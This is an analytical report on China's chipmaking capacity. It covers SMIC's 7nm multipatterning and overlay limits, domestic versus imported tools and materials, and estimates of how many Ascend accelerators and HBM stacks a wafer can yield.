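Small losses accumulate over that many exposures. If misalignment in each exposure ruined 2% of the dies, 89% would survive six exposures, but only 50% would survive 34 (own arithmetic). A 7nm process therefore needs much lower losses per exposure, even though its smaller features leave less room for error.

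ASML's machines improved a great deal before they reached the 7nm node. Van den Brink put overlay error on real chips at 7nm for the NXT:1950i, which ASML's roadmap listed for the 28nm node, and under 3.5nm for the NXT:1980Di. These figures are larger than those in ASML's specifications because they include errors from the wafer and the rest of the process. Raaijmakers reports that the specified overlay error of the machine itself fell from 3nm for the NXT:1950i to 1nm for the NXT:2050i.

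The difference matters in N+3's lowest wiring layer, for example, where the wires are 21.5 to 24nm wide at a pitch of 32.5nm, leaving gaps of about 10nm. To break one wire without touching its neighbours, the scanner should place each edge of the cut in the middle of a gap, with about 5nm to spare on either side. An error of 3.5nm keeps the edge inside the gap, but an error of 7nm damages the next wire (own arithmetic). Overlay figures describe nearly the worst error on a wafer, so most cuts would be off by less than 7nm even on the older machine. But a processor has an enormous number of cuts, and one bad cut can ruin it. In practice, the 5nm margin also has to cover variation in the size of the cut.

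Chinese fabs have some ways around this. The SemiWiki contributor describes a version of SAQP that makes neighbouring lines out of materials that dissolve in different etching chemicals. A cut can then overlap the next line without damaging it, so the scanner can print larger cuts and place them less precisely. In the contributor's example, this also reduces the number of cut masks from four to two. SiCarrier, Yuliangsheng's parent company, has a patent on a similar method. A fab could also run the scanner more slowly to improve overlay, but that would push output towards the 660 wafers in the table.

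A better scanner alone would not guarantee good yields. In SAQP, deposition and etching determine the line spacing, and Rick Gottscho of the toolmaker Lam Research told Semiconductor Engineering that three separate dimensions in the structure must be identical. The SemiWiki contributor partly blames this for N+3's poor yield, because SMIC already owns at least nine of ASML's more accurate scanners (five NXT:2000i and four NXT:2050i). If that is right, SMIC struggles with N+3 even on some of the best immersion scanners available, and Chinese machines would add overlay errors to a process that already has little margin.

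### Sharing the work between Chinese and imported scanners

A 28nm-class Chinese scanner could take over the coarser layers of a 7nm wafer. Chipmakers already print many layers on older, cheaper machines, according to ASML's *DUV lithography systems*. On N+3, the wiring from M4 to M6 has a pitch of 80 to 82nm, about what a 28nm-class immersion scanner can print in one exposure. The mandrels for the fins are even coarser, and the scanner prints them before most other patterns, so they have little to align with. The cuts in M0 would be among the last steps to move to the Chinese scanner.

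The table shows what happens to a fab with ten ASML scanners as it moves more of the 40 exposures to Chinese machines. I calculated the figures from the speeds above. All of the output counts as foreign-tool output.

| Exposures moved to Chinese scanners | Chinese scanners needed | N+2 wafers per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 29,000 |
| 10 | 8 | 39,000 |
| 20 | 24 | 58,000 |
| 30 | 73 | 117,000 |

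Each Chinese scanner adds about 1,200 wafers a month, as many as if it could print every layer of a 7nm wafer itself, because it frees an equal amount of time on the ASML machines. The gain stops when the fab runs out of layers that the Chinese scanners can print accurately. If only ten exposures are easy enough, a ninth Chinese scanner would have almost nothing left to print. The higher rows would require Chinese scanners to take over many of the critical layers.

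Mixing machines also adds some overlay error. When one scanner prints two layers, the small distortions in its lens shift both patterns in the same way, so the errors partly cancel out. ASML lists an overlay of 1.6nm for layers printed on the same NXT:1980Di and 2.5nm for layers printed on different, matched ones. A Chinese scanner and an ASML scanner would probably match less well, which is another reason to start with the coarser layers.

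Splitting the exposures between ASML and Chinese scanners would help most after a ban on servicing the ASML machines. As those failed, SMIC could reserve the remaining ones for the critical exposures and use Chinese scanners for the rest. If half of its ASML scanners stopped working, SMIC could maintain its original output by moving 20 of the 40 exposures to Chinese scanners.

News that a Chinese scanner is "making 7nm chips" therefore does not establish which layers it prints. AI Futures Project notes that little is known about where the Yuliangsheng trial fits in SMIC's production process. If the machine prints only M5, for example, it adds to output that still depends on foreign tools. To estimate all-domestic production, analysts would need to know whether it can also print the contacts and the cuts in M0, and how many of the resulting chips work.

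## Which other tools and materials are still missing?

Even if a Chinese scanner could print every layer of a 7nm chip, a fab would still need other tools to make the chip. Chinese etching, polishing and cleaning tools can probably replace most imported ones. China is weakest in coating and developing, where its best machines in production reach only 28nm, and in inspection, where foreign companies still make most of the tools that Chinese fabs buy. No fab is known to make logic chips on an all-domestic line at any node.

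### How the steps compare

周 and 李 (2026) give some of the most detailed figures in *半导体设备2025年报&2026年一季报总结*, an industry review for the broker Soochow Securities. They divide each Chinese toolmaker's sales by the size of the Chinese market for its tools. The table combines their figures with estimates from Yole Group's *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026* (2026) and world market shares from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It lists the steps roughly from strongest to weakest.

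| Step | Foreign leader | Main Chinese suppliers | Most advanced node in production | Chinese share of China's market, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etching | Lam Research (44% of world dry-etch sales, 2023) | AMEC, Naura | At or near the standard for advanced chips (2026) | 27% for AMEC and Naura alone |
| Polishing | Applied Materials (US firms held 60% of the world market, 2024) | Hwatsing | In use at SMIC, node unclear (2024) | 37% for Hwatsing alone |
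| Cleaning | SCREEN (37% of the world market, 2023) | ACM Research, Naura | Unclear | 28% for three suppliers |
| Deposition | Applied Materials (US firms held 61% of the world market, 2024) | Naura, Piotech, Leadmicro | 28nm for a critical transistor film (2026) | 27% for Naura and Piotech alone |
| Ion implantation | Applied Materials, Axcelis (2026) | Kingstone, CETC, Naura | Unclear | About 12% |
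| Inspection and measurement | KLA (2026) | Skyverse, Jingce, SiCarrier | Unclear | About 12% |
| Coating and developing | Tokyo Electron (89% of the world market, 2022) | Kingsemi | 28nm (2026) | 8% for Kingsemi alone, about 12% in total |

The shares for named companies are minimums for China's total share, since smaller Chinese suppliers add to it. In another table, 周 and 李 put the total Chinese share of etching at 55–65%. That looks too high, because CSET's sales data show that AMEC and Naura make nearly all the Chinese dry etchers on the market.

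Market share is also a poor measure of how well a tool works at a particular node. The next table rates how far Chinese tools could replace imported ones at three nodes (own assessment).

| Step | 28nm | 14nm | 7nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etching, polishing and cleaning | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |
| Deposition | Yes | Mostly | Partly |
| Ion implantation | Partly | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Inspection and measurement | Partly | Little | Very little |
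| Coating and developing | Yes, but with lower speed and reliability | Not yet | No |

The ratings for the stronger steps rest partly on *China Semicap* (Lin, Rasgon and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm Bernstein. It reports only a limited performance gap for many Chinese tools at older nodes. It also finds that, before 2025, advanced logic and NAND flash fabs drove the switch to Chinese tools because their need was more urgent. Some Chinese tools have therefore probably been running on SMIC's 7nm lines for years.

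### Coater-developers

A scanner needs a coater-developer, or track, next to it to coat the wafer with photoresist before each exposure and develop the pattern afterwards. The track also bakes the resist both times. An N+2 wafer goes through this cycle about 40 times for its immersion layers alone.

The track and scanner also have to match mechanically and thermally, so fabs buy them together, according to James. Tokyo Electron dominates partly because its tracks work with most of ASML's scanners. In China, Japanese companies hold 95% of the track market.

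Kingsemi, based in Shenyang, is the main Chinese alternative. In mid-2024 it was the only Chinese company able to mass-produce tracks for immersion lithography. 周 and 李 report that its machines cover 28nm and older nodes, that customers are validating more advanced versions, and that the company trails Tokyo Electron in speed, uptime and range of processes. Its track sales grew by 8% between 2023 and 2025 while the Chinese market grew by 42%, so its share fell from 10.4% to 7.9% (growth rates calculated for this report).

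A breakdown in either the scanner or the track stops both. The previous section estimated that a Chinese scanner available 75% of the time could process about 1,200 N+2 wafers a month. If its track is available 80% of the time and the two break down independently, output falls to about 960 (own arithmetic). The temperature of the track's second bake also affects the width of the printed lines, so uneven baking can make the lines on one side of the wafer thinner than those on the other.

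Kingsemi now has some domestic competition. In September 2025 ACM Research shipped its first track for 248nm scanners, which are two generations behind immersion scanners (Li, *China's ACM ships first KrF coater-developer to logic fab*). A year later Hefei Kaiyue, a former maintenance company, delivered a track to a large Chinese memory maker. According to ChinaTechNews' *Hefei Kaiyue Deploys Flagship 12-Inch Coater-Developer to Advance Lithography Self-Reliance* (2026), this track supports immersion lithography and handles up to 300 wafers an hour. At that rate it would easily keep up with a Chinese scanner making 88 exposures an hour, but 300 is a peak rate, and the machine has only just reached its customer.

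Chinese fabs still have little reason to risk using these machines, because Japan's 2023 export controls, as 周 and 李 list them, cover tracks designed for EUV but not those for immersion. A complete ban would give fabs a reason, though perhaps slowly, because China's ASML scanners already have tracks. If one of those scanners failed permanently, engineers could try to attach its track to a Chinese scanner. Anything made with that pair would count as foreign-tool output.

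A Kingsemi track wouldn't be fully domestic either. The company still imports robot arms and other core parts, mainly from Japan, and is also looking for Chinese replacements for its pumps and hot plates.

### Inspection and measurement

Fabs use several kinds of machine to check their work:

- **Optical inspection** scans the wafer with light and compares neighbouring dies, since a difference between them usually means a defect.
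- **Electron-beam inspection** can see much smaller defects but takes far longer, so fabs use it on samples.
- **Overlay metrology** measures how far one printed pattern has shifted from another, and engineers use the result to correct the scanner.

A production line can run with poor inspection tools, but it will make bad wafers for longer before anyone notices. Suppose a fab starts 1,200 wafers a month and a faulty etching chamber starts damaging every wafer. If inspection finds the fault after a week, the chamber will have damaged about 280 wafers. If the fault goes unnoticed until finished dies fail electrical tests four months later, the total is 4,800 (own arithmetic). Engineers trying to improve yield face the same delay.

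Overlay metrology is especially demanding at 7nm, where a fab has to check about 60 alignments. By a common rule of thumb, a measurement's error should be at most a tenth of the error it is meant to detect. To keep overlay within 3.5nm, the fab needs a tool accurate to about 0.35nm. With a less accurate tool, engineers may adjust a scanner that was already well aligned.

America's KLA leads this market. Its largest listed Chinese rival, Skyverse, increased its sales by 49% in 2025 but still had only 5.1% of the Chinese market, and Jingce had 3.3%. Estimates of Chinese companies' combined share range from below 10% (周 and 李's review) to 25% (China's semiconductor industry association, cited by Tom's Hardware). Yole Group's estimate of 12% fits the companies' reported sales better than 25% does. Much of the Chinese equipment probably serves older nodes, since Yole Group finds that China still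 depends on foreign suppliers for high-end inspection tools.

The sales figures may miss some progress. SiCarrier, the Huawei-linked toolmaker, showed about 30 tools at a trade fair in March 2025, including measurement equipment. CSET warns that its data leave out tools that a conglomerate builds only for its own use, which could include SiCarrier machines in Huawei's fabs. AMEC is developing an electron-beam inspection tool and owns part of Raintree, which makes optical inspection tools. None of these companies has published evidence of a tool that can support 7nm production.

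A fab could start a 7nm line without good domestic inspection tools and accept low yields for several years, but it could not start one without a track. In the all-domestic estimate, the inspection gap therefore affects the assumed yield, and the track gap affects when production can begin.

### Ion implanters

An ion implanter fires atoms into the silicon. The number of atoms, called the dose, helps determine the voltage at which each transistor switches on, and the beam's energy sets how deep the atoms go. The beam's angle matters more in 7nm chips than in older ones, because the atoms may have to reach the sides of the transistors' fins.

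When an implanter has poor control, transistors that should be identical switch at different voltages. Some leak current when they should be off, and others switch too slowly. The chip may still work, but it has to run at a lower speed or use more power. A weak implanter may therefore reduce total compute partly by making accelerators slower, not just by reducing their number.

The main foreign suppliers of ion implanters are Applied Materials and Axcelis, both American. The Chinese suppliers are Kingstone (owned by the listed company Wanye), a subsidiary of the state-owned group CETC, and, more recently, Naura. Yole Group calls implantation a challenging step for China and puts the domestic share at about 12% in 2025. 周 and 李 say only that it is below 20%. Neither source gives the most advanced node at which a Chinese implanter works in production, so the rating of "doubtful" at 14nm and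 7nm reflects missing evidence more than known failures.

A slow implanter is a smaller problem than an inaccurate one, because a fab can make up for low speed by buying a second machine. Implanters account for less than 3% of Chinese spending on the main chipmaking tools, so doubling their number would add little to the cost of a line (own calculation from 周 and 李's market sizes).

### Etching, deposition and cleaning

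China's strength in etching and deposition is valuable because multipatterning uses both heavily. 周 and 李 put the cost of equipment for 10,000 wafers a month at $2.3 billion for a 7nm line and $0.8 billion for a 28nm line. They attribute the higher cost at advanced nodes partly to the repetition of these steps.

AMEC had more than 8,800 process chambers on over 220 production lines worldwide by the end of June 2026, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). Naura sells a wider range of tools, and in 2025 it passed KLA to become the world's fifth-largest maker of chip equipment. ACM Research had 22.5% of the Chinese market for cleaning tools.

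Atomic layer deposition, which builds a film one layer of atoms at a time, is the main gap among these steps. Chinese companies held less than 1% of the world market in 2024, compared with 7% for deposition as a whole, according to CSET. The gap matters for the spacers in SADP and SAQP, where the film's thickness sets the width of the finished line. A film that is 1nm too thick on one side of the wafer makes every line there 1nm too wide.

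A customer has accepted Leadmicro's 28nm atomic-layer tool for the insulating film in the transistor's gate, one of the hardest films at that node, and has ordered more. Piotech launched two atomic-layer tools in 2026. Neither example shows that a Chinese tool can make 7nm spacers, so fabs may still need imported machines for those.

Tools from a Chinese-owned company are not necessarily domestic. Mattson belongs to a Beijing investor, but CSET describes it as based in the United States. It sells machines for rapid heating and for stripping used photoresist. Chipmakers use its machines at 10nm and below, and it had 13.8% of the world market for rapid heating machines in 2025. A Mattson tool assembled outside China would not count as domestic under this report's definitions.

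### Photoresist and photomasks

Four Japanese companies (JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm) hold 72.5% of the market for photoresists that work with 193nm light. Chinese suppliers' share of the immersion type is under 1%.

Factory capacity does not explain this. Nata Opto-electronic, one of the first Chinese companies to make 193nm resist, has a production line that can make 50 tonnes a year. Assuming each coating takes 3 millilitres and the resist is about as dense as water, that would cover 40 immersion layers on about 420,000 wafers a year, or 35,000 a month (own calculation). That is more than half of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity in 2026. Yet Nata's revenue from this resist in 2024 was only a little over 10 million yuan ($1.44 million), according to China Daily's *External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self-sufficiency*.

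The difficulty is getting fabs to trust the product. Every bottle of a resist has to respond to light in the same way, and tiny particles or traces of metal can ruin dies. If a fab switches supplier, its engineers have to readjust the exposure and both bakes for each layer, then run test wafers to check the yield. A Japanese resist that already works costs little compared with the wafers it is used on, so fabs have had no commercial reason to switch.

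Xuzhou B&C says its immersion resists cover 45nm to 28nm and could extend to 14nm. Its chairman, Fu Zhiwei, expects mass production of China's core advanced resists to take another five years, James reports. There are some signs of faster progress. Dinglong opened a line in March 2026 that can make 300 tonnes a year, and two leading fabs have since ordered nearly 1,000 gallons, according to a company announcement reposted by tphuang and colleagues. But the order covers resists for both 248nm and 193nm light, and the announcement does not give the share, if any, that is for immersion.

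A ban on Japanese resist would hurt Chinese fabs sooner than a ban on Japanese tools. Resist usually degrades within about a year, so a fab can't stockpile several years' supply, as CXMT has done with tools.

A shortage of photomask-making capacity restricts the number of chip designs more than the number of chips, because a fab can use the same set of masks for many thousands of wafers. An N+2 chip needs more than 60 masks, about 40 of them for its critical layers. Huawei's 950PR and 950DT share a logic die, so they can use the same masks for it.

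Independent Chinese mask makers are well behind 7nm. According to a report reposted by tphuang and colleagues, Longtu mass-produces masks for 90nm chips and is validating 65nm, Qingyi works at 130nm to 40nm, and Luwei and Guanshi are preparing for nodes below 28nm. This is a forum post about company plans, so it is only a rough guide to the industry. SMIC must already have a source of 7nm masks, probably its own mask shop. It would need a Chinese mask writer and mask inspection machine to make them without foreign tools, and neither is publicly known to exist for 7nm.

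### Quotas for domestic tools

van Gerven (2026), in *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*, cites reports that regulators make the 50% quota for domestic tools a condition of approving a fab's expansion. For older processes, TrendForce reported in June 2026 that the target is expected to rise to about 70% by 2027.

Under these targets, a fab could still import some kinds of tool. Based on the market sizes that 周 and 李 give, tools for deposition, etching, cleaning, polishing and heat treatment make up about 58% of Chinese spending on the main kinds of chipmaking tool. A fab that bought Chinese tools for all those steps would pass the 50% mark even if it imported all its scanners, tracks, implanters and inspection tools. If it also bought Chinese tracks, implanters and inspection tools, it would reach 77% while still importing every scanner (own arithmetic,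 assuming the quotas are measured by spending).

Estimates of the current domestic share of China's chipmaking equipment range from about 22% to 35%. TrendForce's *China's Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026) reports the industry association's figure of 35% for 2025, up from 25% a year earlier and above the official target of 30%. Financial News' *China's Semiconductor Equipment Self-Reliance Exceeds 35%* (2026) attributes the same 35% to the consultancy Deloitte. But Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* (2026) gives 23.2%, and Lin and colleagues estimate that Chinese toolmakers received $11 billion of the nearly $50 billion that fabs in China spent, or about 22%. The lower figures are more convincing as a share of spending because they are consistent with the toolmakers' own revenue. The association may be counting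 machines instead of money, or leaving out foreign-owned fabs.

Yole Group expects the domestic share of spending to reach 39% by 2030, while Lin and colleagues expect 43% by 2028. Imports would still account for more than half of spending in both forecasts. Neither forecast covers all-domestic output, which stays at zero until every imported tool on a production line has a domestic replacement.

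### Is any production line all-domestic?

The closest known case is a memory line built entirely with Chinese tools, on which YMTC would begin trial runs in 2025, the trade publication DigiTimes reported that July (reposted by NewMaxx, 2025, in *YMTC to pilot fully China-made NAND line in 2025*). YMTC makes NAND flash, the kind of memory that keeps data when the power is off. NAND makers increase capacity mainly by stacking more layers, which relies on etching and deposition, so NAND suits China's strengths better than logic does.

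No results have been made public since. The report relied on unnamed supply-chain sources, and it is unclear whether "entirely" included the scanners. In 2025 no Chinese scanner for 193nm light had an established record in production. YMTC could have used older Chinese scanners for the coarse layers and imported ones for the rest, in which case the memory would count as made with foreign tools.

Chinese tools could probably handle every step of making logic chips today down to about 110nm, the resolution of SMEE's 248nm scanner (own assessment). SMEE's 90nm-class machine might extend that slightly if it is in mass production, as SMEE claims. Once Aishengna's immersion scanners pass validation, a 28nm line becomes possible, since Kingsemi's tracks already reach that node. Such a line would have domestic tools but still use Japanese resist and parts.

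Thirteen industry leaders, including SMIC co-founder Wang Yangyuan, have proposed to the government a fully domestic 7nm trial line by 2030. They also want Chinese companies to supply 80% of the country's chips, up from 33% in 2024. TrendForce notes that it is uncertain whether China can meet these targets, and the leaders themselves describe China's toolmakers as "small, fragmented, and weak".

A trial line needs only a few of each machine, and it can tolerate breakdowns and poor yields that a commercial fab could not. But the tools still have to work at 7nm. Kingsemi would have to advance from 28nm to 7nm by 2030, and Leadmicro or Piotech would have to supply films uniform enough for SAQP. With two Chinese scanners and tracks available 80% of the time, the line could process about 1,900 wafers a month (own arithmetic). If the tracks still had Japanese robot arms, those wafers would count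 as domestic-tool output rather than fully domestic output, even if the government announced the line as fully domestic.

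## How many working accelerators come from one wafer?

We calculate that a wafer of Ascend 950 logic dies probably yields about 20 finished accelerators, equivalent to about 10 H100s, on SMIC's existing lines, which use foreign tools. A line with only Chinese tools would probably yield fewer than half as many at first. Both figures depend mainly on the number of defects per square centimetre of silicon, for which no public measurement exists.

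### Counting good dies

Wafers are round and dies are rectangular, so some dies at the edge are incomplete. Engineers call the complete ones gross dies and commonly estimate their number with this formula:

gross dies = π × (d ÷ 2)² ÷ A − π × d ÷ √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. The second allows for the edge, by dividing the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square die. For a 300mm wafer and the Ascend 950's dies of about 400 square millimetres:

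70,686 ÷ 400 − 942 ÷ √800 ≈ 176.7 − 33.3 ≈ 143

The simplest model of yield, the Poisson model, assumes that defects land at random and that a single one ruins a die:

yield = e^(−D × A)

D is the defect density, so D × A is the average number of defects per die. The formula gives the share of dies with no defects.

Epoch AI's phone chip example is enough to work out a defect density. If 70% of dies measuring 137 square millimetres (1.37 square centimetres) work, then:

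D = −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37 ≈ 0.26 defects per square centimetre

The table applies that density to larger dies (own arithmetic).

| Die | Area (mm²) | Gross dies | Yield | Good dies | Two-die accelerators before packaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 phone processor | 137 | 459 | 70% | 321 | – |
| Ascend 950 | 400 | 143 | 35% | 50 | 25 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 | 80 | 18% | 14 | 7 |
| Close to the maximum size | 800 | 65 | 12% | 8 | 4 |

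The 70% figure is Epoch AI's assumption. It is plausible because SMIC has had a lot of practice with the process. Huawei has shipped over 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*. But SMIC makes the Kirin 9020 on N+2 and the Ascend 950 on the newer N+3, so the estimate of 25 accelerators also assumes that N+3 has as few defects as N+2, which may not be true.

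### What yields does SMIC actually get?

All public yield figures come from unnamed industry sources or analysts, and the earliest reports gave no reliable percentage. Before Huawei had finished designing the 910C, Shilov's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* described low yields for Huawei's AI processors at SMIC. Yields were low partly because foreign suppliers, wary of US sanctions, were reluctant to service their machines, which then broke down more often and produced more defective chips.

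In February 2025 the Financial Times reported a yield of nearly 40% for the 910C. According to Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, this made the Ascend line profitable for the first time, and Huawei was aiming for 60%. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* cites a later Bloomberg report of about 20% yield for Cambricon's largest dies.

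| Date | Product and process | Yield | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Ascend 910C, N+2 | Nearly 40% | Industry sources, through the Financial Times and Tsai and Li |
| Late 2025 | Cambricon's largest dies, N+2 | About 20% | Bloomberg, through Tom's Hardware |
| After September 2025 | N+3 and N+4, no product named | About 20% | TrendForce's estimate |
| Undated, before production | SMIC's "5nm" process, no product named | About 30% expected | Chosun Biz, reposted on SemiWiki |

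The number of working accelerators implied by TrendForce's 20% yield depends on the die size it refers to. If it referred to a 140-square-millimetre phone processor, the defect density would be 1.15 per square centimetre, and only 1% of the Ascend 950's dies would work. Huawei would need about 1.9 million wafers to make the 1.07 million 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026, more than twice SMIC's estimated advanced capacity for the year. If the 20% referred to dies of 400 square millimetres, the defect density would be about 0.4 per square centimetre, and a wafer would give 14 accelerators before packaging (own arithmetic). The second reading is much easier to reconcile with Huawei's production.

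### Why 18% and 40% could both be right

The Poisson model predicts a yield of 18% for the 910C's dies, less than half the reported 40%. SMIC's process may produce fewer defects than Epoch AI assumed. A 40% yield at that die size implies a defect density of about 0.14. The gap could also come from different definitions of a working die.

An AI die consists largely of identical cores. Designers can include more cores than the finished product needs, so that a die with one faulty core still meets its specification. Suppose that cores cover 70% of the die and one of them is spare. At the original defect density of 0.26, the 910C's die yield would rise from 18% to 39%, and the 950's from 35% to 61% (own arithmetic). This modest redundancy would be enough to explain the whole difference, but the 70% is invented, and Huawei has not disclosed how many spare cores its dies have.

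Companies can also sell partly defective dies as slower or cheaper products, which Tom's Hardware suggests for some of Cambricon's failed dies. Companies may differ on whether they count such dies as good. A die that works but misses its target speed or voltage can also count as a failure, although it has no defect of the kind the Poisson model describes. The 40% might also refer to finished packages. If packaging ruined a quarter of the good dies, the die yield would be 53%.

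Defects also tend to cluster, for example where a tool scratches the wafer or sheds particles. Ten defects in one die ruin one die, while ten scattered defects can ruin ten. A common correction adds a clustering parameter, α:

yield = (1 + D × A ÷ α)^(−α)

A small α means that defects cluster strongly, while a very large α gives nearly the same yields as the Poisson model. If α is 2 and the phone chip's yield is held at 70%, die yield rises from 35% to 41% for the 950, from 18% to 26% for the 910C, and from 12% to 22% for an 800-square-millimetre die (own arithmetic). If defects cluster, the Poisson model therefore underestimates yield most for the largest dies.

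Both corrections suggest that 25 accelerators per wafer is low for a mature N+2 line. But N+3's tighter wiring reduces the number that work, and TrendForce considers N+2 China's most stable and highest-yielding advanced process. The Poisson figure is therefore a reasonable middle estimate for the 950.

### The move to smaller dies

In March 2026, TechInsights judged that N+3 would not suit data-centre chips because of the limits of DUV and the newness of the process. It added that China might keep developing N+3 anyway for national pride. The argument against N+3 is strong for dies near the 800-square-millimetre limit, because only about eight per wafer would work.

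Huawei had already moved to smaller dies. According to Epoch AI, the 950PR was in mass production on N+3 in the first quarter of 2026. Its two dies are each about 40% smaller than the 910C's, though still almost three times the size of the N+3 phone processor that Ahmad and Wagner measured at about 140 square millimetres. *The $100 Billion Question*, another TechInsights analysis, argues that smaller dies and advanced packaging could give Chinese companies reasonable yields, large volumes and a commercially viable product. The March warning therefore looks too broad when applied to all data-centre chips, though it looks right about large dies.

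At equal defect density, the smaller dies raise the number of accelerators per wafer from 7 to 25. Each 950 is slower than a 910C, so compute per wafer rises less, from about 5.7 to 12.7 H100-equivalents before packaging (own arithmetic). Almost all of that gain comes from discarding less silicon. Compute per square millimetre of good silicon barely changed, even though N+3 is denser. This may be partly because Huawei used some of the 950's area for circuits that make the chip easier to program.

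Huawei's roadmap will offset much of the gain in accelerators per wafer. Huawei plans to double performance in each of the next two generations, but the expected move to N+4 adds only about 20% to transistor density. Epoch AI concludes that most of the improvement must come from larger dies, more dies per package, or both. If the next Ascend had four 400-square-millimetre dies, a wafer would supply 12 accelerators instead of 25, each twice as fast. The wafer's total compute would stay about the same, so H100-equivalents per wafer are a safer basis for long-range estimates than accelerator counts.

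### Yield on Chinese tools

All these yields come from lines with imported tools. A line with Chinese scanners, tracks and inspection tools would probably have more defects, because the scanners align patterns less accurately and engineers would take longer to find faults. The next table shows how more defects would affect an accelerator with 800 square millimetres of logic, made from either two dies or four (our own calculations, before packaging).

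| Defects per cm² | Yield at 400 mm² | Accelerators from two-die designs | Yield at 200 mm² | Accelerators from four-die designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 35% | 25 | 59% | 45 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 9 | 37% | 28 |
| 1.0 | 2% | 1 | 14% | 10 |

A defect density of 0.5, roughly double the figure assumed for SMIC, is a plausible starting point for a domestic line, but no data support it. That density would reduce output to 9 accelerators per wafer. At 1.0, the 950 as now designed would be nearly impossible to make in quantity.

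Huawei could respond by halving the size of its dies again. This helps more when the process is worse. Before rounding, output rises 1.8-fold at the lowest defect density in the table and nearly eightfold at the highest. The real gain would be smaller because each extra die needs some of its area for circuits that communicate with its neighbours, which leaves less for arithmetic. Signals between dies also take more time and power than signals within one. Still, a government that cared more about volume than performance per chip could get useful output from a process that no commercial designer would accept.

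### Packaging losses

Manufacturers test dies before packaging them, so they can build a two-die accelerator from dies that already work, but every connection in the package must also work. CSIS's industry sources said that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. Epoch AI assumes 80%. Patel and colleagues assume packaging yields below those of ASE and Amkor, two of the world's largest packaging contractors.

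At an 80% yield, the 25 accelerators from a wafer of Ascend 950 dies become 20, or about 10 H100-equivalents. A domestic line with 0.5 defects per square centimetre would produce about 7 working accelerators per wafer, or 3.5 H100-equivalents (own arithmetic).

Packaging yield depends partly on the number of components. A 910C combines two logic dies with eight memory stacks. If 80% of packages work and each of the ten components is equally likely to cause a failure, each one goes in successfully 97.8% of the time. The 950DT has only four memory stacks, so at the same success rate about 87% of its packages would work. A future design with four logic dies and eight stacks would fall to 77% (own arithmetic, ignoring smaller dies in the package). When a package fails, the manufacturer usually loses everything in it, including good memory, which is scarcer in China than logic.

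### Stacking logic dies

Huawei's longer-term plan, LogicFolding, is to split a circuit across two or more layers of transistors and join the layers face to face through tiny copper pads, a technique called hybrid bonding. *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (He, 2026), by the head of Huawei's chip business, reports that the first phone processor made this way has 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million. That figure counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one, so, as Ahmad and Wagner point out, it is not comparable with the density a fab prints on a single wafer. Huawei launched the processor, which TrendForce's *Huawei, Xiaomi Unveil New Foldables on Same Day* (2026) identifies as the Kirin 9050 Pro, in a folding phone in September 2026. The Ascend 990 is due to adopt the method around 2030, and Caixin Global's *Huawei's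 Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026) dates the more aggressive versions for Ascend to 2030 or 2031.

Stacking puts more compute in each package, but each layer still uses a die from a wafer. Two wafers of 950-sized dies contain about 100 good dies at 35% yield. If Huawei tests the dies first and then stacks them in pairs, it gets at most 50 stacks, with no more working transistors in total than the 100 separate dies. If it bonds whole wafers together before cutting them, some good dies end up attached to bad ones. Only 12% of the stacks would have two good layers, leaving about 18 instead of 50 (own arithmetic). The July version of He's paper lists wafer-to-wafer bonding among its keywords, which suggests that Huawei uses this more wasteful method, at least for phones. He claims a yield of about 100% "with smart redundancy", but this appears to describe the bonding step, which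 cannot repair a die that was already faulty. Shorter wires let a chip run faster, and He reports a gain of nearly 13% in the phone processor's top speed. An equal gain in an Ascend would add about 13% to the compute from each good die, far too little to offset the good dies lost to whole-wafer bonding.

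## How much high-bandwidth memory could China make?

Each Ascend 950DT uses a pair of logic dies and four HBM stacks, so the 25 pairs that SMIC might get from one wafer need 100 working stacks. CXMT would have to process about eight memory wafers at its present yields to make those stacks (own arithmetic). Chinese companies could supply enough HBM for about 300,000 950DTs in 2026 and two million in 2028 if CXMT expands as analysts expect. All of that memory would come from production lines that use imported tools.

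### Building a stack

HBM is made of stacked DRAM dies, which store each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The vias that connect the stacked dies take up space, so an HBM die holds less data than an ordinary DRAM die of the same size. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) gives densities of 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre for SK Hynix's HBM3 and 0.296 for its ordinary DDR4 memory.

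The memory maker adds solder bumps to the front of the wafer before mounting it on a carrier for thinning. After thinning, the maker etches the wafer again to expose the ends of the copper vias and adds bumps to the back, so that each die can connect to the dies above and below it. The top die needs no vias and has bumps on only one side.

Testers pick out the working dies, and bonding machines stack 8 or 12 of them on a base die, a logic die that passes data between the stack and the processor. The vias are about 40 microns apart, so the machines have to place each die to within a few microns. Samsung and Micron put an insulating film between the layers, then heat and press the layers one at a time. SK Hynix melts all the joints in the stack at once and fills the gaps with a moulding compound, which is faster and removes heat better. It is unclear which method CXMT uses. A final test checks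 whether the stack reaches its rated speed without using too much power or overheating.

### Why taller stacks lose more

A single bad joint can ruin a stack, so the losses multiply with each layer:

stack yield = (yield of one bond)^(number of bonds)

An 8-high stack has eight bonds, including the one to the base die, and a 12-high stack has twelve. The table shows my calculation of the effect.

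| Yield of one bond | 8-high stacks that work | 12-high stacks that work |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% |
| 97% | 78% | 69% |
| 95.6% | 70% | 59% |

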